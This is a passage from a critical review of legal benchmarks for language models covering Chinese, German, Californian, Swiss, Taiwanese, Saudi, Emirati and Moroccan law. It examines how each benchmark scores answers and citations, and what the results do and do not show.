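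A further weakness of the combination task is that a model can sometimes answer it without knowing all three outcomes. The task should be harder than the single-system task, which requires only one correct outcome, yet 15 of the 17 models scored higher on it. Qwen3-8B scored 94.8 percent on China, 89.6 on California and 57.1 on Germany when asked about them separately. If it had to work out all three and its errors were independent, it would get about 48 percent of the combinations right (0.948 × 0.896 × 0.571), but it got 89.2 percent. Elimination probably explains most of the difference. A model that knows only that a Californian teenager can cancel the membership can reject every option that has California wrong, and may be left with just one.

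A model may be able to choose the right answer without the facts. A second study, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), gave models only the four answer options for each question in Ukraine's examination for judges. Ovcharov first removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer this way. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5 percent of the remaining 8,128 right, about twice the rate expected from guessing. One question asks what a child under 14 may do without a parent. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", as in the Ukrainian code, and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions", which isn't a legal phrase. Someone who knows the code's wording can tell them apart without reading the question.

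Ovcharov found no such leak in LEXam's Swiss exam questions, where the options only point to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"). CrossLex's options are complete legal conclusions, more like the Ukrainian ones, so testing models on CrossLex with the facts removed would be a useful check. Outside researchers could not do this when the CrossLex paper came out, because Yang and colleagues were withholding the data until a conference accepted the paper.

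Using a Qwen model to write the questions seems a less serious problem. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found, mainly in translation, that a model has an advantage on benchmarks it wrote. But *Silencer* (2025) traced most of this advantage to reference answers supplied by the model under test, and CrossLex takes its reference answers from legal sources and has people check them. The scores also show no large advantage for Qwen3.7-Max, which led the combination task by less than a point and was 15 points behind Claude on matching.

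### Scoring the citations

CrossLex also requires models to cite the provisions that support each answer. It scores these citations with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's citations that are in the reference list) and recall (the share of the reference list that the model cited).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark's main measure, Grounded Joint, gives credit for citations only when the answer is right:

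Grounded Joint = (1/N) × the sum, over all N questions, of (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) × (F1 of the citations)

Suppose a model answers correctly and cites two provisions, one of which is among the three in the reference list. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is 0.4, and the question contributes 0.4 to the sum. A wrong answer contributes 0, even if its citations match the reference list exactly.

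Grounded Joint scores are far below the scores for answers alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the single-system questions correctly, but its Grounded Joint score was only 46.1 percent. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, had the highest Grounded Joint score on that task at 66.6 percent, while GPT-5.6 scored 59.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.6. On the combination task, GPT-5.6 fell to 38.6 percent and Claude to 51.5.

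F1 measures how closely a model's citations match a particular list, so Gemini's score does not mean that half of its citations were false. If the list for the German membership question had sections 107 and 108, a model that cited only section 108 would score 0.67, and one that added a relevant section from outside the list would lose precision. Curran and colleagues' lawyers looked up whatever provision the model cited, so they could accept one they had not expected. CrossLex's own filter also seems to have been more lenient than F1. It kept only questions on which Gemini 3 Pro's citations matched the sources, and it seems unlikely that the model's successor knows less than half as much law.

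### What the matching scores show

Models inevitably score somewhat lower on the matching task, because they have to get three things right and can't use elimination in the same way. Based on their single-system scores, Claude Opus 4.8 would get about 95 percent and Llama-3.3-70B about 89 percent if matching were no harder than answering three single-system questions correctly, with independent errors, but they got 86.9 and 27.6 percent.

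For Llama, this is good evidence of a real gap. It usually got at least part of a matching question right, and its citation F1 was only slightly lower than on the combination task (25.8 percent against 29.7), so it was evidently attempting the questions but assigning outcomes to the wrong systems. Claude's gap is much smaller, and some of it may come from the choice of questions, since Yang and colleagues relied particularly on fact patterns with differing outcomes to build the matching task.

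GPT-5.6's result is the most striking in the paper, and it is harder to believe. Its score for getting all three assignments right (43.7 percent) is only a little below its scores for the separate systems (46.6 to 50.7 percent), so it must have got all three wrong on at least 42 percent of the questions. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 48 percent. A model that confuses two legal systems will usually still get the third right, and both models were almost perfect when asked about one system at a time. So many completely wrong answers seem more likely to come from replies that were in the wrong format or broke off early than from confusion about the law.

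The citation scores support the same conclusion. CrossLex computes citation F1 whether or not the answer is right, so assigning outcomes to the wrong systems should not affect it much. But GPT-5.6's citation F1 fell from 39.3 percent on the combination task to 18.7 percent on matching, and Gemini's fell from 49.7 to 24.4 percent, while Claude's and Qwen3.7-Max's hardly changed. Scores would fall by about half if the scoring program found no readable citations in half the replies.

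A matching question could enter the benchmark only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answer during filtering. Their successors got fewer than half of these questions right, as did DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose predecessor was the third model in the filter. A difference in prompts or output settings between filtering and testing seems the likelier explanation. Newer models sometimes do worse on a particular task, but it would be strange for three companies' models to lose the same ability at once. The paper's discussion doesn't address the discrepancy.

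None of this is proof, but publishing the raw replies, or just the share that the scoring program could not read, would settle the question. Until then, the 43.7 percent is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 confuses legal systems. The results for Llama and Qwen3.5-35B are better evidence of a gap between knowing a rule and assigning it to the right system. Qwen3.5-35B went from 98.3 percent on combinations to 37.3 on matching, while its citation score fell by only about four points.

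### Do the errors favour American law?

The single-system task gives little sign that models lean towards American law, since most did not do best on California. China had the highest or joint-highest score for 13 of the 17 models, which is not surprising when 13 of the 17 come from Chinese developers. Germany had the lowest score for 15. The exceptions were Gemini, which made no mistakes, and Llama, which was weakest on China. The differences between legal systems are tiny for the strongest models. The percentages are consistent with 77 questions per system, so GPT-5.6's 98.7 percent on Germany would be a single mistake. The differences are large for the smaller models. Qwen3-14B scored 61.0 percent on Germany and 94.8 percent on China, while GLM-4-9B scored 62.3 and 85.7 percent.

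The results of the matching task look more like a lean towards America. Nine models did best on California, and Llama scored 35 points higher there than on China. But none of the four closed commercial models (GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3.7-Max) did best on California, and GPT-5.6 and Gemini scored slightly lower on it than on the other two legal systems.

A high California score could result from American bias or from California's outcome being the easiest to place. A model that gave the Californian outcome to every system would get all the California assignments right and fail on the others wherever the law differs. But in the membership example, "the teenager may cancel" stands apart from two similar rules about parents, so a model might place it correctly without such a bias and then mix up China and Germany.

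Swapping the outcomes under the German and Chinese codes can't explain all of Llama's errors on China. A swap makes both assignments wrong, but Llama was wrong on China in 57.6 percent of questions and on Germany in only 34.0 percent, so in at least 23.6 percent it got Germany right and China wrong. In those questions, it may have given China the Californian outcome, repeated the German one or picked a decoy that was wrong everywhere. Yang and colleagues could find out by counting which system's rule each wrong assignment came from. Their published accuracy figures don't show whether a model replaced Chinese law with American law.

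A model that does well on questions about one country's law may still fail to match facts to that law correctly. Qwen3.7-Max correctly answered all the single-system questions on China and 93.5 percent of those on Germany, but on the matching task it scored 79.5 percent for China and 94.4 percent for Germany.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of improving the results. The first was retrieval, which means searching a collection of legal texts and adding the matches to the prompt. Their retriever identified which legal system the question was about, then searched that system's laws with BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. This helped models choose the right answer in some settings but raised Grounded Joint scores only a little. Evidently, having the right statute in the prompt wasn't enough, because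 the model still had to connect it with the right conclusion.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better. The researchers trained some of the smaller models on CrossLex's training questions with LoRA, which takes little compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights. Citations and Grounded Joint scores improved substantially, and accuracy stayed high. Some of the fine-tuned models came close to much larger commercial models, and a few overtook them, especially on citations.

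It is unclear how far that improvement would carry over to new legal problems. Yang and colleagues put all questions about a given fact pattern in either the training set or the test set, but each legal issue has seven fact patterns that rest on the same rules, and these could be split between the two sets. A model could learn in training that sections 107 and 108 govern a German teenager's purchase, then be tested on the same rule with a different purchase. Memorising the rules and citations for 55 issues would therefore be enough to raise the score. Testing the models on issues left out of the training data entirely would show whether they had learned anything more general about telling legal systems apart.

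Testing the fine-tuned models on a legal system absent from their training, such as Egypt's, would be harder still. Many Arab codes borrow from Egypt's, so a matching task covering several Arab states would have to use issues on which their laws differ.

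## Exams and codes from civil-law countries

Applying the law in a civil-law country usually means finding the article that covers the problem, breaking the article into conditions, checking the facts against each condition and stating the legal consequence. Exams and court records from Switzerland, Taiwan and elsewhere test how well models do this. They also bear on the common worry that models trained largely on English text will reason like common-law lawyers wherever the question comes from.

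### Applying one article

A question from Taiwan's public examinations shows the steps. A widower gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and gives his other son the same amount to open a shop. He dies soon afterwards, leaving 3 million in cash. How much of it goes to the son who studied abroad?

- The provision is Article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code. Children normally inherit equal shares, and this article adjusts the shares for certain gifts that the parent made while alive.
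- It has four conditions. The recipient must be an heir. The gift must come before the death. Its purpose must be marriage, setting up a separate household or running a business. And the parent must not have declared otherwise when making it.
- The shop money meets all four. The study money fails the third, because education isn't a listed purpose.
- The consequence is that the shop money counts as part of the estate and as something the shopkeeper has already received. The estate is therefore 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 million, and each son's share is 2.25 million. The shopkeeper has already had 1.5 million, so he gets another 0.75 million and his brother gets 2.25 million.

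*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) put this question to 13 models, and all of them got it wrong. Eleven chose 1.5 million, and two chose 0.75 million, the shopkeeper's amount. A solver can reach 1.5 million by ignoring both gifts (3 ÷ 2), which means missing the article, or by counting both ((3 + 1.5 + 1.5) ÷ 2 − 1.5), which means misapplying its third condition. The paper gives only the chosen options, so it is unclear which mistake the eleven models made.

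### Swiss law exams

*LEXam* takes its questions from 340 exams that the University of Zurich's law faculty set between 2016 and 2023. It has 2,841 open questions, with reference answers by the professors, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. About 63 percent of the open questions in the test set concern Swiss law. The rest cover international and foreign law or subjects such as legal history, and one course is on American business law. The total score therefore doesn't measure only civil-law reasoning.

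For the open questions, models are instructed to give exact citations, down to the paragraph of an article. Three model judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) then score how closely each answer matches the professor's, and the lowest of the three scores counts. GPT-5 came first with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.8, GPT-4o 56.9 and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 10.0. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. The order at the top depends on the judge, because GPT-4o alone scored Gemini 2.5 Pro four points above GPT-5.

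A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.4, 12 points below its predecessor, and this result looks wrong. Reasoning models had a combined limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) for their thinking and their answer, so some of its answers may have been cut off.

To check the judges, three of the researchers, all with Swiss law degrees, independently marked the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their marks differed by 1.95 points on average, and their weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones, was 0.49. For each lawyer, the researchers then checked whether that lawyer's mark or the combined judge's mark was closer to the average of the other two lawyers' marks. The combined judge's mark was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

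That is good evidence that the judge is about as reliable as one more lawyer would be, but that standard was not hard to meet. About half the time, giving every answer 3 out of 10 would have come closer to the other lawyers' scores than the left-out lawyer did. The researchers also tried several combinations of judges on these same 50 answers and chose a cheap one that passed, so the margin is probably slightly inflated.

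The multiple-choice questions in *LEXam* list up to five statements about the law, and each option is a claim about which of them are correct. On 385 questions with five statements each, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6 percent with four options to 35.6 percent with 32. *LEXam* treats such drops as a sign of guessing and reliance on superficial cues, but much of this drop is expected from the arithmetic. Five statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so with 32 options a model has to judge all five correctly. If its errors are independent, a model that is right about 81 percent of the time on each statement will get about 36 percent of the questions right (0.813⁵ ≈ 0.355).

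The newest models in the paper were tested on a version with 16 options, where GPT-5.2 scored 52.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Two people also answered 30 of the four-option questions on Swiss law for comparison. A bachelor's student scored 60 percent and a doctoral-level lawyer scored 80 percent, while GPT-5 scored 62.7 percent on the full four-option set. The two people's scores differ by only six questions, so the comparison is rough at best.

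Models did better on English questions than on German ones, and better on international law than on Swiss law. These two comparisons overlap heavily, because all but nine of the 1,596 open test questions on Swiss law are in German, while most of those on international law are in English. The lower scores on Swiss law may therefore reflect the language of the questions rather than trouble with civil law. The 385 multiple-choice questions are all on Swiss law, and about a third are in English, but they may not isolate the effect of language either. The English ones appear to be exactly the 137 questions from the introductory course on Swiss law, so models may do better on them only because that course is easier. Both groups are the same size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has identical scores on English questions and on the "interdisciplinary" category that contains this course.

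When the researchers read the answers, they found citations of nonexistent laws and court decisions, inaccurate paraphrases of statutes and answers to questions that were not on the exam. In one question, two people living in Switzerland and one living in France sign a contract under which disputes go either to arbitration in Switzerland or to French courts. One of the Swiss residents wants to start arbitration against the other. Examinees must say whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act applies in determining whether the clause is valid. According to the reference answer, that depends on whether the arbitration has its seat in Switzerland and whether at least one party lives abroad. The model cited a different article of the act and explained which country's law governed the clause. It had failed at the first step, which was to find the right provision, and the judge gave it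 0.2 out of 1.

*LEXam* acknowledges that some of its reference answers may be out of date, because some of the exams are ten years old and the law may have changed since.

### Taiwanese exams and judgments

Chen and colleagues built three tests for Taiwan, whose codes show strong German and Japanese influence. The first has 16,493 multiple-choice questions from the public examinations of 2020 to 2024. The second has 117 essay questions from the exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. Two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade the essays by checking each point in the official marking scheme. In the third, which uses 535 judgments, a model reads the facts of a criminal case and must give the sentence and the provisions that apply.

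The table shows percentages for eight of the 13 models, all from 2024 or 2025. The essay column gives the share of marking-scheme points that the model covered fully and correctly, and the sentence column gives the share of the model's prison terms that were within three months of the court's.

| Model | Multiple choice | Essay points | Sentence | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0 | 27.6 | 50.3 | 5.7 |
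| GPT-5 | 76.7 | 28.6 | 40.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.9 | 27.6 | 39.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 19.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 9.0 | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama-Taiwan-70B | 63.4 | 9.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 60.5 | 3.6 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 44.9 | 0.9 | 56.8 | 9.9 |

Multiple-choice scores hide large differences between models. Qwen3-235B is only three points ahead of GPT-4o on multiple choice, but it fully covered more than twice as many essay points. Even GPT-5 omitted almost a third of the essay points entirely.

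Based on the marks given by model judges, five models would have passed the bar exam, but none would have qualified as a judge or prosecutor. Qwen3-235B came first in this comparison, even though GPT-5 has more points right and fewer wrong in the essay counts. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues caution against treating the result as a contest with human candidates, because models marked the models' essays and people marked the candidates'.

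The scoring method probably explains part of why the citation scores are so low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got half of the prison terms within three months, which seems unlikely for a model that gets 94 percent of the law wrong. The scoring program extracts citations down to the paragraph and item, so it may have counted the right article with a missing paragraph number as an error. It classed 24.1 percent of Claude's citations as provisions that don't exist. Curran and colleagues' lawyers, who looked up each provision by hand, almost never found an invented statute.

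Llama-Taiwan-8B did worse than almost every other model on the exams but did best on citations and prison terms. Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data included many Taiwanese judgments and that it was partly reproducing them.

### Do common-law benchmarks test a different skill?

Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks from common-law countries put too much weight on comparing cases. In their account, an American exam question on accidents requires the model to compare new facts with earlier cases and work out the rule behind them, while a Taiwanese question requires it to apply a rule already stated in the statute, often one that depends on exact wording. If so, a good score on the American questions would be weak evidence of how well a model can answer the Taiwanese ones.

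The paper's data all comes from Taiwan, so it can't directly test whether civil-law and common-law questions need different skills. If they do, some models should do well on one kind and badly on the other. The paper doesn't report the same models' scores on a common-law benchmark, so readers can't check whether the rankings change.

The data mostly show that models don't know the law well enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.4 percent on constitutional law, which has few provisions, and 78.1 percent on administrative law, which has many that change often. The 290 questions that every model failed cover 149 different statutes, most of them obscure, such as the one on the organisation of the National Palace Museum. Llama-Taiwan-70B, which had extra training on Taiwanese text, beat the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Chen and colleagues also cite LawBench, a benchmark on mainland Chinese law, where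 models generally did better when the prompt contained the statute. These results can all be explained without a difference in how lawyers reason. The inheritance question may be an exception, but only 11 of the 290 questions come from the Civil Code.

In a translation experiment, GPT-4o answered the 2024 questions in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, and its overall accuracy was about the same in each. English should have lowered the score if it pushed the model into common-law habits that hurt its answers. But its effect varied by statute: English raised accuracy on the law that requires officials to declare their property, which draws on an American ethics act of 1978, and lowered it in areas where Taiwan sets its own numerical limits, such as tax. This pattern would be expected if English led GPT-4o towards American rules, but terms blurred in translation could also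 explain it. Even if the first explanation is right, the model would be borrowing the content of American law rather than its method.

The description of common-law benchmarks is also only partly right. In many LegalBench tasks, the model must apply a rule stated in the prompt to some facts, which is close to applying a code. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench includes statutory tasks but consider them a small part of it.

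So the data support the narrower claim that a score on American law is weak evidence of whether a model knows Taiwan's statutes. To test the claim about reasoning, researchers could give the same models two sets of problems, one solved by comparing cases and one by applying an article, with the cases and articles supplied in the prompt. Knowledge of the law would then matter much less, and a model that did well on only one set would be evidence of two separate skills.

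### Comparing countries

Another approach is to compare scores across legal traditions. Ovcharov's Multi-Legal-Bench sets the same tasks in five European countries, and a companion benchmark covers Ukraine. All six are civil-law countries and each has its own language, so the benchmark can't show whether scores differ by tradition once language and task are held constant. It leaves out the United States and the United Kingdom because their court data lacked the labels that the tasks need.

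Scores can differ widely within one legal tradition. When seven of the tested models had to identify the type of court, their agreement with the official label (kappa) was between 0.99 and 1.00 for France and between 0.36 and 0.43 for Poland, both civil-law countries. If one of them had been a common-law country, the gap would have looked like strong evidence of a difference between legal traditions.

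Much of the variation comes from the documents and the scoring. When Ovcharov masked the words that revealed the form of a Dutch document, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8 to 52.3 percent, little better than always giving the same answer, while Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed (100.0 to 99.9 percent). An earlier version of the scoring program also marked correct Czech answers wrong if they contained accent marks. Fixing this error raised the range of the seven models' scores on the form of Czech decisions from 0.3–74.8 percent to 69.8–93.1 percent.

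Ovcharov suggests adding Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which share a language but have separate legal systems. That would help separate the effect of language from that of national law, but all three are civil-law countries, so it would not test the effect of legal tradition. Researchers could test that in Canada by asking matched questions, in French or English, about Quebec, which has a civil code in both languages, and New Brunswick, a common-law province that publishes its statutes in both. CrossLex already includes a common-law system, California, and the strongest models did about as well on it as on China and Germany when asked about one system at a time.

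### Common-law reasoning in a civil-law answer

Imported common-law reasoning would be visible in the text of an answer. A model might write that an earlier judgment binds a Swiss court, or compare the facts with those of an earlier case without setting out the conditions of an article. None of these three benchmarks tests for this. *LEXam*'s list of common errors doesn't include it, Chen and colleagues leave the reasoning in predicted judgments for later work, and Ovcharov's tasks mostly require a single label. At most, the error can be inferred from low scores, which could equally come from not knowing a statute, a reply that broke off or a faulty scoring program.

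Testing whether a model relies too much on precedent would take some care, since citing a judgment isn't a mistake in itself. In the Swiss arbitration question, the reference answer relies on a Federal Supreme Court decision to settle whether the foreign party must be part of the dispute or only of the contract. The model lost marks partly for leaving that decision out.

Researchers could start with models' existing answers to *LEXam*'s open questions. For each court decision an answer cites, a Swiss lawyer would record whether the model treats it as binding or as guidance on how to read an article of a statute. Asking the models the same questions in German and English would then show whether they treat decisions as binding more often in English.

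## Statutes and court judgments of Arab states

Most Arab states also have written codes, but a good score on Swiss or Taiwanese exams can't show whether a model can answer questions on Moroccan criminal procedure or Saudi company law. Researchers have built tests for a few Arab states, mainly Saudi Arabia. In the easiest tasks, a model only has to read a legal text in Arabic. In harder ones, it has to recall a rule, find the article that governs a case, or reach the same verdict as the court.

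### American contracts in Arabic

*ArabLegalEval* (Hijazi, AlHarbi et al., 2024) is an early benchmark built from Saudi documents and four LegalBench tasks translated into Arabic with Opus MT. In one of the translated tasks, the model reads an online service's terms and answers a yes-or-no question about the user's rights. The other three use contract clauses and privacy policies. Legal experts gave Opus MT an average score of 4 out of 5 on five sample texts.

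Hijazi and colleagues chose these four tasks because they depend little on local law. This made the tasks easy to translate, but it also means the scores show little about a model's knowledge of Arab law. For example, if the terms let a company close an account without notice and the question is whether the user is entitled to notice, the model can find the answer, no, in the clause itself. The task doesn't cover whether a Saudi court would enforce the clause, so a model could get full marks with no knowledge of Saudi statutes.

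Among GPT-4 and other models of its time, the best F1 scores were 99 percent on contract clauses, 90 percent on terms of service and 66 percent on deciding whether a description matches a privacy-policy clause. The 66 percent score could be due to weak reading of Arabic, poor translation or the difficulty of the task. It isn't evidence that the models don't know Saudi law, because the task doesn't involve any.

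Translation can also make a reference answer wrong. *Jais 3* gives the example of a school mathematics problem in which a child copies out the alphabet several times. The reference answer is based on 26 letters, but the Arabic alphabet has 28. A translated legal question could have the same problem if its answer depended on an American age limit or deadline.

*ShariaBench* (Togmanov, 2026) tests models on Islamic finance, which prohibits interest and has its own rules for contracts, insurance and alms. It compares translated questions with native ones, which people wrote in the target language. In six languages, the models' ranking reversed between the two sets. Open-weight models did well on translated questions and worse on native ones. Models were also overconfident on translated questions and underconfident on native ones.

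A buyer who chose a model by its score on a translated test might therefore choose the wrong one. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of translation, because native questions may also cover different material. Some were also longer, and Togmanov found that accuracy fell sharply on long questions in languages with complex word forms. But difficulty alone is a weaker explanation for a change in the models' ranking, since harder questions would normally lower every model's score.

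Togmanov also had models calculate amounts under Islamic finance rules, using templates that generate problems with new numbers. Models specialised in mathematics did much better than larger general ones. Models most often failed at deciding whether a condition was true or false, which is also the central step in applying an article of a code.

*SAHM* (2026) avoids translation by basing its Arabic questions on an Arabic source, the 52 standards of AAOIFI, an organisation that sets rules for Islamic banks. These standards are neither statutes nor the rulings of a single school, though some states, including Bahrain, require Islamic banks to follow them. A model that answers questions about the standards correctly may still answer questions about a particular country's banking law incorrectly.

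### Saudi questions written by models

The Saudi part of Hijazi and colleagues' benchmark has 10,583 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote them from regulations and circulars on two official websites, with three Arabic exam questions in each prompt as examples of style. GPT-4 then removed questions that didn't meet the researchers' criteria. The researchers tested GPT-4o only on the questions Claude had written, to prevent an unfair advantage.

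GPT-4o scored 76.8 percent, or 79.1 percent with a few solved examples in the prompt. The other four models scored between 68.1 and 68.2 percent without examples. Such similar scores are odd because the four include the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and the larger version should have learned far more Saudi law. If the figures are right, the questions measure legal knowledge poorly, perhaps because a model can answer many of them from the wording alone. A mistake in the published table would also explain the similar scores.

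### With and without the statute

Hijazi and colleagues also asked the models 79 questions from official Saudi lists of frequently asked questions, both with and without the governing text. Every model did much better with the text. The researchers examined the answers and found that a model could often copy them from the text, so the questions given with the text tested reading rather than legal reasoning.

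The clearest figures come from the United Arab Emirates. *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026), a Stanford leaderboard, used open questions written by Arab legal experts, and a model judge graded the short answers from 0 to 1. The best score was 0.99 with the statute in the prompt and 0.495 without it.

Almost all of the top-ranked models' errors disappeared when the models were given the statute, so missing knowledge explains the low scores much better than faulty reasoning does. Mai and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

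This doesn't show that models reason well about Emirati law in general, because they were given the right statute and questions with short answers require little legal argument. If the statute gives a buyer six months to complain about a defect, a model can report that deadline without being able to judge whether a particular buyer complained in time.

The two scores may also come from different models. The 0.495 came from LLM-X, a model made by Arabic.AI, which helped develop the leaderboard. To keep the comparison fair, Mai and colleagues had models answer without reasoning first, so they excluded models whose reasoning can't be switched off, such as Gemini 3. Models might recall more of the law if they could reason before answering.

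Newer results suggest that the gap has narrowed. *Jais 3* reports that, with reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.6 percent on the same Emirati questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash 78.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 77.3. Each figure combines answers with and without the statute, so it can't be compared directly with 0.495. But if the two sets of answers have about equal weight, GPT-5.6 Sol must have got at least 60 percent right without the statute, even if it made no mistakes with it.

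Part of the improvement comes from cleaning the data. The Jais team removed 11 of the 200 questions after three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all found serious faults in them. The team had checked only questions that at least one strong model got wrong, so the cleaning was likely to raise scores. But if a model got 49.5 percent of the 200 questions right, removing 11 of its wrong answers would raise its score only to about 52 percent. The rest of the rise must come from better models, reasoning or more lenient grading.

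In a comparison of Saudi and European data-protection law, Alrajeh sometimes asked models for an article that doesn't exist. The models correctly said there was no such article in 89 percent of answers about the GDPR and 50 percent of those about the Saudi law. They did worst on deadlines that appear in Saudi Arabia's implementing regulations but not in the law itself, such as the 72 hours for reporting a data breach. In six of nine answers about these deadlines, the model cited an article of the law anyway. The models' stated confidence in their false citations averaged 0.91, so it couldn't have helped a user spot them.

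Most of these errors look like imperfect recall of Saudi law. When a question had a real Saudi answer, 40 percent of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. In 15 chances, the models never gave the GDPR's article number for a right that exists only in the GDPR. They sometimes invented a Saudi article for such a right, and may have carried over the European idea without its number. There are too few answers to say how often that happens.

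### Moroccan exam questions

Moroccan law combines French-influenced codes, Maliki fiqh and local custom. *MizanQA* (Bahaj and Ghogho, 2025) collects 1,776 questions from Moroccan exams and question banks. A legal expert first discarded documents based on outdated legislation. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the questions from page images, and volunteers checked them against the originals.

The questions are less varied than the mix of sources suggests. Criminal law accounts for 847 questions and civil procedure for another 460, together almost three-quarters of the total, so the overall score mainly reflects performance in those two areas. Only 104 questions are about family law, where fiqh has the most influence, and custom has no category of its own.

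Many questions have several right options, and the model isn't told how many. Strict accuracy gives a point only if the model chooses all the right options and no wrong ones. Bahaj and Ghogho also give partial credit:

partial credit = (right options chosen − β × wrong options chosen) / number of right options

Negative results count as 0. The penalty β is 1 or 0.5.

Suppose a question has five options, of which A, B and C are right, and the model chooses A, B and D. Its strict score is 0. Its partial credit is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, with β = 1, and (2 − 0.5) / 3, or 0.5, with β = 0.5. A model that chose only A and B would get partial credit of 0.67 with either value of β.

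A weakness of the lenient version is that it can reward ticking every box. A model that ticks all five scores (3 − 0.5 × 2) / 3, or 0.67, which is more than the model that ticked two right options and one wrong one. With β = 1, both models score 0.33, and under strict accuracy both score 0.

Strict accuracy has a different problem, illustrated by the paper's sample question about what happens when certain officials are accused of a crime committed on duty. Options A to E each describe part of the procedure, F is "all the answers are correct", and the reference answer is F alone. A model that selects A to E has selected every correct description of the procedure but scores 0, with or without partial credit. The paper doesn't report how many questions are like this, so it is hard to tell how much they lower the scores.

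The table gives percentages. The last column compares how confident the models were with how often they were right.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Partial credit (β = 1) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.1 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.8 | 50.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3 | 46.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 31.3 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 24.3 | 35.9 | 48.5 |
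| ALLaM-2 7B | 15.3 | 26.9 | 51.4 |

All six models are from 2025 or earlier and were prompted to answer without showing any reasoning. Current models would probably do much better, but nobody seems to have published their scores.

To measure calibration, Bahaj and Ghogho asked each model for its confidence in each option it chose and multiplied these levels together, so two options at 90 percent give 81 percent for the whole answer. They then grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a group's average confidence is 80 percent but only 50 percent of its answers are right, the gap is 30 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. It doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but Llama 3.3's error of 59 points can't come from underconfidence alone, because the model was right only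 a third of the time.

Scores varied by field of law. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a strict accuracy of 64.9 percent on contracts and obligations, 58.6 percent on the constitution and 39.6 percent on criminal law. Bahaj and Ghogho suggest that contract law is easier because it resembles the law of other countries. If so, a model may have reached the right answers using French law, and the scores can't rule this out.

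They also conclude that models struggle with the Family Code because it combines Islamic principles with modern human rights. Their figures don't support this. Five of the six models had a higher strict accuracy on the Family Code than on the whole benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.3 percent. A separate "family law" category had lower strict scores, but with partial credit four of the six models did better on it than on the whole benchmark. This difference may arise because its questions have more correct options. Both categories are small, with 38 and 66 questions.

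### Finding the governing article

*ALARB* uses Saudi commercial cases to test whether models can work out which articles of law are relevant to the facts. The reference answers are the articles that the court cited. Lawyers have to do the same work when they hear a client's story, whereas exam questions usually make clear what they are about.

The researchers first tried to search eight statutes and their regulations automatically. They converted every article and the facts of each case into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looked for the closest matches. The results were so poor that they switched to multiple-choice questions, where the options were one article that the court had cited and three that it hadn't.

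When the wrong options were random articles from the same statute, GPT-4o chose correctly 90.4 percent of the time. When the wrong options were the articles closest in meaning to the right one, it scored 76.8 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 77.3 percent. AceGPT-v2-8B, a small model adapted for Arabic, fell from 81.8 to 52.7 percent. Models could therefore often recognise the general topic without being able to tell neighbouring rules apart. Some of the close alternatives may also have been relevant to the case even though the court didn't cite them, which would make the scores on the harder questions too low.

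Shibli, Alhothali and Alharigy (2026), in *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives*, investigated why searches fail to find the statutory articles that govern a case. They used 200 invented Saudi cases in which someone asks a court to confirm a divorce. The governing articles come from the Family Law (252 articles) and the Law of Evidence (129 articles). Their main measure scores each search by the rank of the first correct article (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on down to tenth) and averages the scores over the cases.

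The best of 16 embedding models scored 0.849 on Family Law articles and 0.001 on Evidence articles. It scored only 0.087 on Evidence articles when it searched the Law of Evidence alone. This is probably because a story about a divorce is full of words about marriage. If a wife says that her husband divorced her by telephone and he denies it, the judge needs the rules on who must prove a disputed claim and when a party must swear an oath, but the story may not mention proof or oaths.

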